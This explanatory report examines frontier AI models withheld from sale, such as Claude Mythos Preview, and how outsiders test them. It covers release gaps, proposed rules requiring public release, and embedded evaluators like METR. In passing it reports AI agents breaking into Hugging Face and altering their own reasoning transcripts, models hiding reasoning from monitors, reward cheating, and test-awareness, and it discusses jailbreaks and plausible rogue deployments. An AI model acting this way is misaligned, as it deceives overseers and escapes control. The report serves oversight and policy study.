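# What independent scrutiny is lost when the strongest AI systems are never sold

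## Which AI systems are withheld from sale, and how outsiders test the rest

Companies that build large AI models normally use a new model themselves before they sell it. Their engineers write code with it, and their researchers use it to run experiments and help build the next model. This use inside the company is usually called internal deployment. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research, and that outsiders have little oversight of this use.

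Independent checking of AI has mostly begun once a model is on sale. Anyone with an account can then try to make it misbehave, run a study on it, or report that it did something alarming. A withheld model, which its developer uses or shares with chosen partners but does not offer for general sale, misses most of this scrutiny.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects several definitions of "internal", which differ on who counts as an insider. Meta's covers only models that Meta's own personnel can use, while another allows access for a few outside experts chosen by the company. Neither fits a model that a hundred or more outside organisations can use but the public cannot. For the purpose of scrutiny, such a model still counts as withheld.

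### Four ways of withholding a model

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the US company Anthropic, went through most of the stages between secrecy and sale. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, this worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a model back from general staff use for a 24-hour internal "alignment review", a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. An early version went to employees on 24 February 2026.

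Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks later, and said it would not sell the model generally. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and any buyer could have used it to attack as well as to defend. Anthropic instead gave access to partners that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. Its written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from general sale, and the company states in a footnote that it had other grounds for the decision.

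In June Anthropic put Claude Fable, a model of the same class as Mythos, on general sale. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. Anthropic still vets users before giving them access to the Mythos models. It extended the partner programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but US export controls then temporarily stopped it from offering Mythos 5. By November it was selling Mythos 5.2 at a listed price, though only to approved security teams and life scientists.

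It helps to separate four situations here, because outsiders lose something different in each.

The mildest form of withholding is a delay of some weeks before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes weeks or months of internal testing and use as the normal pattern among leading companies. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have followed this pattern, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The practice is not new, since OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before it released GPT-4. Outsiders eventually get the model, but the company has already been using it by then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, objected to this early on in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which compares testing before release with crash tests for cars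 and choking tests for toys. Such tests make sense when the main danger is to the customer, but they come too late if the danger starts when the company first runs the model.

Mythos Preview was released to chosen partners in April. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted several models in the first five months of 2026 that went only to selected bodies under "trusted access" schemes. Partners are outsiders and will notice some things about a model, but their job is to fix software, and studying the model is at best a secondary task.

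Selling a model with added safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, lets the public learn far more about it than withholding it would. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, and they score almost alike on a test of scientific research tasks, at 74.6% and 75.3%. A buyer of Fable can therefore learn a good deal about Mythos. But the safeguards limit outside testing in the areas they cover. Anthropic reports a 76.3% score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, for Mythos 5.2 only, and a member of the public trying to check that figure on Fable would run into the safeguards.

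There is little evidence about models that are never released at all. The most likely examples are research models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Either model may yet go on sale, perhaps in altered form. Outsiders cannot distinguish a model that its developer will never sell from one that it will sell later.

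Permanently withholding the strongest models from sale is therefore mostly a prospect so far, but the companies take it seriously. Mills, who drew on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to reserve future top models for internal use, with some employees afraid that these models are too unsafe to release. Some researchers had already anticipated this in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected public release. These numbers are small, so they should not carry much weight as a forecast.

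One interviewee described a way of withholding a model from sale that the public might not notice. A company trains a very large model but never releases it, partly because it costs too much to run and partly because rivals could copy its abilities from its answers. The company then uses it to train cheaper models, a process called distillation, and sells those. Outsiders would be testing the distilled models, and it is unclear how much they would learn about the original, since a weaker model may lack exactly the abilities that cause concern.

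### How far ahead the internal models are

The release gap is the difference, in time or in capability, between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it sells. Measuring it requires a common scale for models that have not all been given the same tests. One such scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) into one score per model.

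*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model gets one number for capability, C, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty, D, and a statistical fit picks the numbers that best reproduce the scores people have actually observed. The paper likens this to item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the textbook form of that theory the expected score is

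1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the test separates strong from weak candidates. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores one half. Around that point scores rise almost in a straight line with capability, and they flatten out near zero and near full marks, which is why an old, easy benchmark says little about a new model. Two models with no test in common still end up on one scale, provided that other models link their tests.

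Anthropic keeps its own variant of this index, AECI, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the AECI scores of Anthropic's public models and several unreleased snapshots, dating each snapshot by the day when most employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post of November 2026, Brinton used that chart to calculate the gap between the best internal and the best public model for every day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled Fable back.

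Points on this scale are easier to interpret when converted into time. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimates from the same chart that scores rise about 29 points a year, which makes 5 points roughly nine weeks of progress. A cruder check gives a similar answer. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, or about four months. At that rate, 5 points is two and a half months. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch's scale and Anthropic's may not match.

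The best available estimate of the gap at Anthropic over that stretch of 2026 is probably about two months, but it is uncertain. It covers only one company and starts on the day staff got access to a large jump in capability, so a longer window might give a lower average. The estimate could also be too low, because a model that only a small research team could run would not be counted until most employees had it. Outsiders can't rerun the benchmarks on snapshots that Anthropic has not released. The gap also varied widely. dprkay found two snapshots that were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public models of the same date, about three weeks of progress, whereas more than three months passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable.

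Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, gives two reasons to think the gap will grow in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. First, when progress speeds up, the same delay in weeks means a bigger difference in capability. If the trend doubled to 58 points a year, a nine-week delay would amount to a 10-point gap. Second, Patel expects the delay itself to lengthen, because release takes work on safeguards, interfaces, cloud partners and legal review, and a company in a race would rather spend that effort on its next model. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named pressures in the opposite direction, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. It seems hard to tell from the outside which pressures will be stronger.

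Another measure of the gap is whether independent testers see a model before the company's own staff start to rely on it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, put this question to AI companies in a survey, and the published table has three answers. One company completed its external safety tests before broad internal deployment, and another completed them after. The third answered "partial", saying that outside evaluations of cyber-offence, scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims) and situational awareness (the model's grasp of its own circumstances) came before deployment. In reply to a related question, one company said that it had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, and another said that it made the same effort for internal as for external use. Three self-reported answers cannot establish an industry norm, but they show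 that the companies shared no common practice and that staff at one or more of them were widely using a model before the outside tests were done.

### What a tester can see

Public access has limits, which matter when comparing it with possible replacements. A tester's access level is how much of the model they can see.

With black-box access, which is what customers of a closed model get, the tester sends in text and reads the answers. Black-box testers may have different versions of a model, however. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards. A tester with that version can find out what the model is able to do, while a customer finds out what the safeguards let through. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or its unedited written reasoning. White-box access includes the weights,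 the billions of numbers that make up the model, and in its fullest form the training records too.

Deeper access to a model can change what a test concludes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured "unverbalized evaluation awareness", meaning internal signs that the model took a situation to be a test without writing so. Its researchers then suppressed those internal patterns to study their effect. A black-box tester would have seen a well-behaved model and had no way of knowing whether it behaved well because it detected a test.

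A tester's findings also depend on which version they get. The results in Anthropic's document describe the final snapshot of Mythos Preview unless it notes otherwise. But the employees who began work on 24 February had an early version, and the document attributes several problematic actions to early internal versions. A tester who received only the final model could have missed these actions, even with careful testing.

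When a company stops selling its best closed model, the public loses a lot of access to it, though that access was shallow. An invited evaluator, an outside body that tests a model with the developer's consent and on agreed terms, may well get deeper access than any customer had. Anyone can study the weights of open-weight models, though usually not their training records, but by Epoch's figures these models are some months behind the best closed ones.

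### What public access makes possible

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that public scrutiny gives released systems at least some accountability, because companies often make real improvements once a problem becomes visible, and that internal deployment "eliminates this mechanism entirely". "Entirely" is accurate for a model with no outside users, but too strong for one that is released six weeks late or shared with 150 partners. How much scrutiny remains depends on the kind, and public access supports at least three kinds with quite different requirements.

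Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, requires access to the model itself. Testers should have the same version that people are using, with the same tools and permissions, because a model that can only chat gives an attacker fewer ways to cause trouble than one that can run code on a company's servers. A handful of skilled people can find serious weaknesses, so red-teaming can in principle continue after a model leaves the market, as long as the developer gives the right people access. However, it would no longer include attackers whom nobody thought to invite.

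Academic researchers also need access to the model, but above all they need freedom to publish. A researcher with an ordinary account chooses the question and doesn't need the company's permission to publish unwelcome results. Other researchers can then buy access and repeat the work, if that version is still on sale. Invited evaluators often give up some of this freedom in return for better access, for instance by granting the company a contractual right to remove information from the public report (a redaction right). Timing is a bigger problem for research than for red-teaming because a study may take months. A company that is two months ahead when the study starts could be a whole model further on by the time it is published.

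The more a model is used, the more likely someone is to see a rare failure. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million sessions. The chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is one in a million. A test team that runs 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of catching it. At three million sessions, which a popular product can pass quickly, the chance is about 95%, though someone still has to recognise the failure and report it. Rare failures are a real concern with the strongest models. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but warned in the same passage that its rare misaligned actions "can be very concerning".

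A large number of sessions would not be enough on its own, either. The calculation assumes that every session is an independent sample, and customers' sessions come close to that because customers bring tasks that no tester would think of. The Mythos Preview partners could have run millions of sessions between them and still have given the model only one kind of work.

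## Should companies release the models they use themselves?

The simplest remedy for what the public loses when a company keeps its best model to itself would be to make the company release it. In late 2026 two writers proposed rules that would require this. Many of the people who build the models think releasing them would be reckless, and some of their reasons are good.

### The case for withholding

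A developer that sells a model to the public has little control over who uses it, so it relies on safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs misuse classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as work on a biological weapon. Some users get round both safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. Patel, who favours release, describes the worry that a determined user can keep trying new prompts until one works, and that the monitors that check the model's reasoning may not detect it.

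People with bad intentions already get past the safeguards on models that are on sale. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts a report that Anthropic published in September 2026 about "bad actors" who had repeatedly bypassed its safeguards. They attempted, and often carried out, activities that ranged from misinformation campaigns and cyberattacks to the development of biological weapons, though this doesn't prove that anyone finished such a weapon. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

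The risk of misuse depends heavily on the number of users. If one person in ten million has both the skill to break the model's safeguards and the wish to do something terrible with it, 100 million users would include about ten such people, while 5,000 employees would most likely include none. A company can also vet its employees and log what they do.

A release also helps rivals. A foreign laboratory could copy the model's abilities from its answers and use the model for its own AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei says the lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

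Some consequences of a release are also permanent. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that developers do not go back and add new safety methods to old models. A model that resists jailbreaks today may be trivial to break in 2035, while its biological knowledge will be just as deadly. As Mcmurchie acknowledges, this argument applies mainly to models whose files anyone can download, since the danger could come from an open equivalent a year later. A company that runs a model on its own computers can end further misuse by customers by switching off public access, as METR notes in a footnote, but it can't take back what those customers have already learned or copied. METR regards training as much harder to reverse than either release or internal use, because thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, even if the company withholds the model from the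 public.

Many of the companies' own employees no longer believe the newest internal models can be released safely, according to the November 2026 Axios article in which Mills described the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. One idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models inside the leading companies and let outsiders reach them only through products for particular fields, such as science or business.

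The technical reasons Mills reports, however, are mostly about control. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning those rewards by cheating. Companies also read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the most advanced internal models have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the monitors. A model can cheat or deceive its monitors in the company's own data centre, so this testimony is at least as strong a reason not to use the models as not to sell them. Anthropic seems to accept this. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could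 slow its releases.

### Amodei's waiting period

The main proposal for release amends an idea from Amodei. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law with five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to develop the next one.

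Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait for itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the wording. Parekh adds that staff may still use the model for safety and security work. That exemption is sensible, but it leaves Anthropic to decide which research counts as safety, and a better way of training a model to follow instructions could make models both safer and more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and it may grow longer. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference between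 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

Häggström, who wants development to stop, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that covers the stage when AI takes over AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They explain that the effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei, in his first essay, had written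 of gaining "an extra year or two". The simulation's results depend heavily on its assumptions, but the mechanism is simple and would probably operate in reality too.

Anthropic announced other delays in the same essay, and sources disagree about one of them. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first long stage of building a model. Constantin and The Straits Times agree with Lotz and say pretraining will now start in January. The pause in general releases is separate and lasts until the classifiers improve. Anthropic also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

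The 14-day wait combined with the release pause is awkward for outside scrutiny. Under its own commitment, Anthropic may start using a new model for AI research on the fifteenth day, while the public release has no fixed date because it depends on better classifiers.

### The case for release before use

Patel's amendment would close that gap by keeping the waiting period but requiring the model to be public throughout it. No model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Before releasing a model, companies could still take the time they need to make it honest and build safeguards against its use for weapons and cyberattacks. They could also have the public version refuse to do advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work during the wait.

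Brinton had proposed a simpler rule a week earlier, with no waiting period. Under it, companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Brinton concedes that the rule would not slow AI enough on its own, but thinks it is clear, companies could afford it, and the United States could keep its lead over China.

The rules differ a good deal in practice. The table applies them to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff first used on 24 February 2026, and treats Fable, which went on general sale in June, as the public version. Patel also links the two, saying Anthropic should not have been free to use Mythos for AI research unless Fable was out. The dates are approximate because Amodei's waiting periods start at the end of training and staff began with an early version.

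| Rule | When AI research with the model may start | Approximate date for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's present commitment | 14 days after training | 10 March |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days after training | 25 April to 25 May |
| Brinton's rule | On public release | June |
| Patel's rule | 90 days after public release | September |

Patel's case for the rule has roughly these steps:

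1. Building the next model is the most dangerous thing a company can do with the current one.
2. Before a company can trust a model with that job, it has to solve all the problems that stand in the way of a safe public release, and others besides.
3. A company that cannot yet release a model safely is therefore not ready to use it for AI research.
4. If nothing changes, companies will stop releasing anything close to the models they use themselves.
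5. Public use has benefits that internal use lacks, so the law should require it first.

The first step depends on what a misbehaving model could do inside the company. Patel imagines a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) corrupting the training data of future models and leaving weaknesses in the sandboxes, the sealed environments where companies test models. The next generation would have all the dangerous abilities of the present one and more, and could escape more easily. He compares a company that withholds a model but uses it for AI research to an owner who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby.

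Besides speed and effort, Patel gives a political reason for companies to withhold their models. He expects AI to start doing some white-collar jobs from end to end within a year or two. Each release would then threaten another group of workers, and a company might prefer to avoid the backlash by improving its models privately. Releasing models would also become less rewarding, because a company that expects to reach superintelligence first stands to earn far more from that than from selling its current model. This is plausible for a company that believes it is close. But Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and The Straits Times mentions pressure from investors to release models, which works against Patel's prediction, at least for now.

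He expects public use to provide practice in correcting models' behaviour, show the public and governments what AI can do, reduce the concentration of power in the leading company, and make the race less intense. Brinton also thinks the lag in releases harms transparency and intensifies the race. The worry about concentration extends well beyond people who fear superintelligence. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames that fear for decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated.

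The rule would also slow development. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. A delay that long would use up between a third and two thirds of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese companies, unless they slowed down as well. Patel's rule would cause a longer delay, since its 90 days begin only once the model is public. He wants it to bind the whole industry, which would keep American companies from losing ground to each other but not to China.

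### Safe for the public and safe inside

Everything so far depends on the claim that a model too risky for the public is also too risky for AI research. METR's 2025 essay gives a reason to doubt it. The essay distinguishes harm by malicious customers from three dangers that exist even without customers: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A safeguard that works well against one of these can be useless against another.

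A classifier that looks for questions about pathogens would not catch a model quietly planting a flaw in its successor's training data, because the model would have no need to mention pathogens. Conversely, confining a model to a sealed cluster of computers, recording everything it does and having people check each change it makes to important code could contain a badly behaved model, but would not stop a customer from persuading it to design a weapon. A perfectly obedient model might even be among the worst to sell, because it would obey customers who wanted to cause harm.

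The second step in Patel's argument is too strong as it stands, because a company has to make a public model withstand use by millions of strangers, but not a model that only its vetted staff can reach. Anthropic's delays follow this division. It made general release conditional on better misuse classifiers, and full internal use conditional on better monitoring and controls. A company does have an interest in drawing the line there, since it can then keep using models it does not sell.

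Patel's argument about monitoring is stronger. He argues that monitors that fail to catch a model helping someone to make a bioweapon cannot be trusted to catch rogue agents in a data centre. Whether this follows depends on why the monitor failed. If a user split a dangerous question into twenty harmless ones, we learn little about rogue agents from the failure, but if the model hid its reasoning, the company has the same problem with rogue agents. There is some evidence of the second kind of failure. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports on a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Manning said that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their own reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super,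 super unreliable".

There is a weaker version of Patel's argument that does not need the two sets of problems to overlap. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates it as a matter of stakes: take the smaller risk before the larger one, and if you can't convince yourself that the smaller one is safe, don't take the larger. But a risk depends on how likely a harm is as well as how bad it would be. Write p for the probability of a disaster and H for the harm it would do. Internal use is the smaller risk whenever

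p(internal) × H(internal) < p(public) × H(public).

Suppose a release had a 5% chance of leading to a disaster, and a disaster from internal use would be ten times as bad. Internal use would be the smaller risk only if its own chance of disaster were below 0.5%. Nobody has reliable figures for these quantities, but the example shows that a company can consistently withhold a model and use it internally, provided it has good grounds to think an internal disaster very unlikely. Those grounds need to be stronger the worse such a disaster would be.

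The rule would also expose the public to the risk of misuse on top of the risk of an internal failure, because the company would still go on to build the successor after 90 days of public use. The added risk is worth taking if public use reveals problems that the company then fixes, making an internal failure sufficiently less likely. Whether it does depends largely on what outsiders find when they can buy access.

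### Safeguards that stay off inside the company

Patel's rule would push companies to build good safeguards but would not make them use those safeguards on their own staff and agents. At the GovAI briefing in September 2026, Chan said that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He also doubted that the tests published before a release represent how the companies have actually used the model.

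OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted to running models with protections off. Gioino reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company said its monitoring did not catch them. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they hacked three companies during testing.

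These admissions concern tests, and a tester may have a good reason to switch safeguards off, as with the helpful-only versions. They do not establish how companies protect the models their staff use every day. Chan called the missing safeguards only "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents and cited no particular case. Even so, Gioino's account seriously weakens the case for treating a safe public release as proof of safe internal use. Customers and the company's own agents may be using the same model under very different protections, and the customers may well have the stronger ones.

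A company's reason for withholding a model therefore matters a great deal. If it worries only that outside users will get past the classifiers, it can reasonably use the model internally under strong controls. If it withholds the model because its own researchers cannot tell what the model is doing, Patel's objection fully applies, and AI research is the use it should most avoid. Mills's sources describe both worries, but outsiders currently have to rely mostly on a company's word about which one led to a decision.

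### What a safeguarded version shows

A company that complied with Patel's rule would normally still sell a version with safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, and those safeguards would limit what outsiders can test. Patel would even let companies block the model's use for advanced machine-learning research, which he thinks is what makes internal use so dangerous. This concession protects the American lead, but it also prevents the public from watching the model do the research that the rule is supposed to clear it for.

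Permissions also differ. A customer's copy of a model works on the customer's files, while the same model inside the company may be able to edit training code, start experiments on thousands of chips and exchange messages with other agents. Customers might never see a tendency to sabotage a successor, because they can't give the model a successor to work on.

A workable rule would need to limit how much the public and internal versions may differ, and someone with access to both would have to check. Patel's example lets a public version with extra safeguards stand in for the internal one. A company could stretch that allowance by selling a smaller model distilled from the one it uses, or by training the internal version further after the release. It might also withdraw the public version halfway through the 90 days, much as Anthropic rolled Fable back for a time in 2026, and a law would have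 to settle whether the 90 days keep running in the meantime.

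## The case for a few outside evaluators with deep access

Checking how far a company's internal model differs from the version it sells requires access to both, and customers only get the version for sale. AI companies have begun to give a few outside experts access to the internal model, and to the staff and records around it, on the understanding that the experts will tell the public what they conclude. Some of these experts are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

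Supporters claim that half a dozen outside evaluators with deep access can learn things about a withheld model that millions of customers could not learn about a model on sale. Companies began to act on this idea in 2026, so there is now some evidence to judge it by, most of it from one organisation, METR.

### What outsiders learn by working inside

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, for instance if the model corrupts the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, including whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond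 to worrying behaviour. Finally, a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened too early in development for a test of the finished model to have covered it. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, is itself becoming an embedded evaluator and so stands to gain from this argument. But the argument is hard to fault, because a customer can't examine a version that the company replaced months before the release, or find out whether anyone read the alerts.

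Customers never see, for example, the software a company uses to detect misbehaviour by AI agents working on its own computers. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and had found several new ones. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also found a number of weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified the repairs, according to Bot Mutiny. The two exercises took about nine person-weeks in total, and ordinary use by customers would not have produced the same findings.

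An evaluator with access to internal documents can also compare what a company publishes with what its staff write privately. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which set out its case that its models are acceptably safe. In the public version of the August 2026 report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private numbers to calculate the speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got a factor of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

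The public wording was not false, but it would have given readers too firm an idea of how far the company was from doubling its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

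### The terms that companies have offered

In his September essay calling for slower growth in AI capabilities, Amodei also asked every leading AI company to accept embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if others didn't. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and then attacks it. Amodei wants the evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He calls this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. That seems right for a promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, since outsiders can't see which model the company's researchers are using.

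Amodei also points to a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The method is similar, because in both cases an outsider sits with the staff and sees confidential records as they are made. But a bank supervisor has much more power, acting for the state with the law behind any demand, while METR is a non-profit that Anthropic has invited in. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, which is tolerable because they can make a bank change its conduct. METR can't make Anthropic do anything and has influence mainly through what it publishes, so what Anthropic may cut from METR's reports matters a great deal.

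On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members work with company equipment in a space that Anthropic provides, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's analysis, but it can redact certain sensitive information.

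Anthropic explains the redaction right by saying it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this information on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

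Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and it is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatability may be the hardest of these to achieve with a withheld model, because if six people test a snapshot that the company replaces a few weeks later, nobody else can repeat their test.

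Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge is broad enough to cover either giving six people staff passes or having a finished model tested for a fortnight.

OpenAI's first agreements show how much the wording matters. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge to embed evaluators and give them employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) finds that claim plausible but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of what Altman had promised.

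OpenAI gives four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, access to some of its internal resources, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

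These investigations are serious, but an assessor given an agreed set of files is less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Much of the value of embedding somebody comes from such chance discoveries.

### A month inside four companies

Before either company made these commitments, METR had tried a broader but shallower arrangement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, whether or not the company was about to release anything. Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview during that month, six weeks before the company announced it. An assessment tied to public releases would have come later, or not at all for a model that the company never sold.

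Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their raw written reasoning, which companies often hide from customers. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

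The report focuses on the danger of a "rogue deployment", METR's term for a group of AI agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let an attempt succeed). It drew on its own tests of internal and public models, what the companies told it, and an earlier exercise in which one of its staff had probed Anthropic's monitoring.

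METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It did not think the agents could make one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. But it expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in 2026.

"Plausibly" is a cautious word, and the finding does not mean that METR caught any agents setting up on their own. But it covered four of the leading AI companies and the use of models that no customer could access. Academics with ordinary accounts probably could not have made it.

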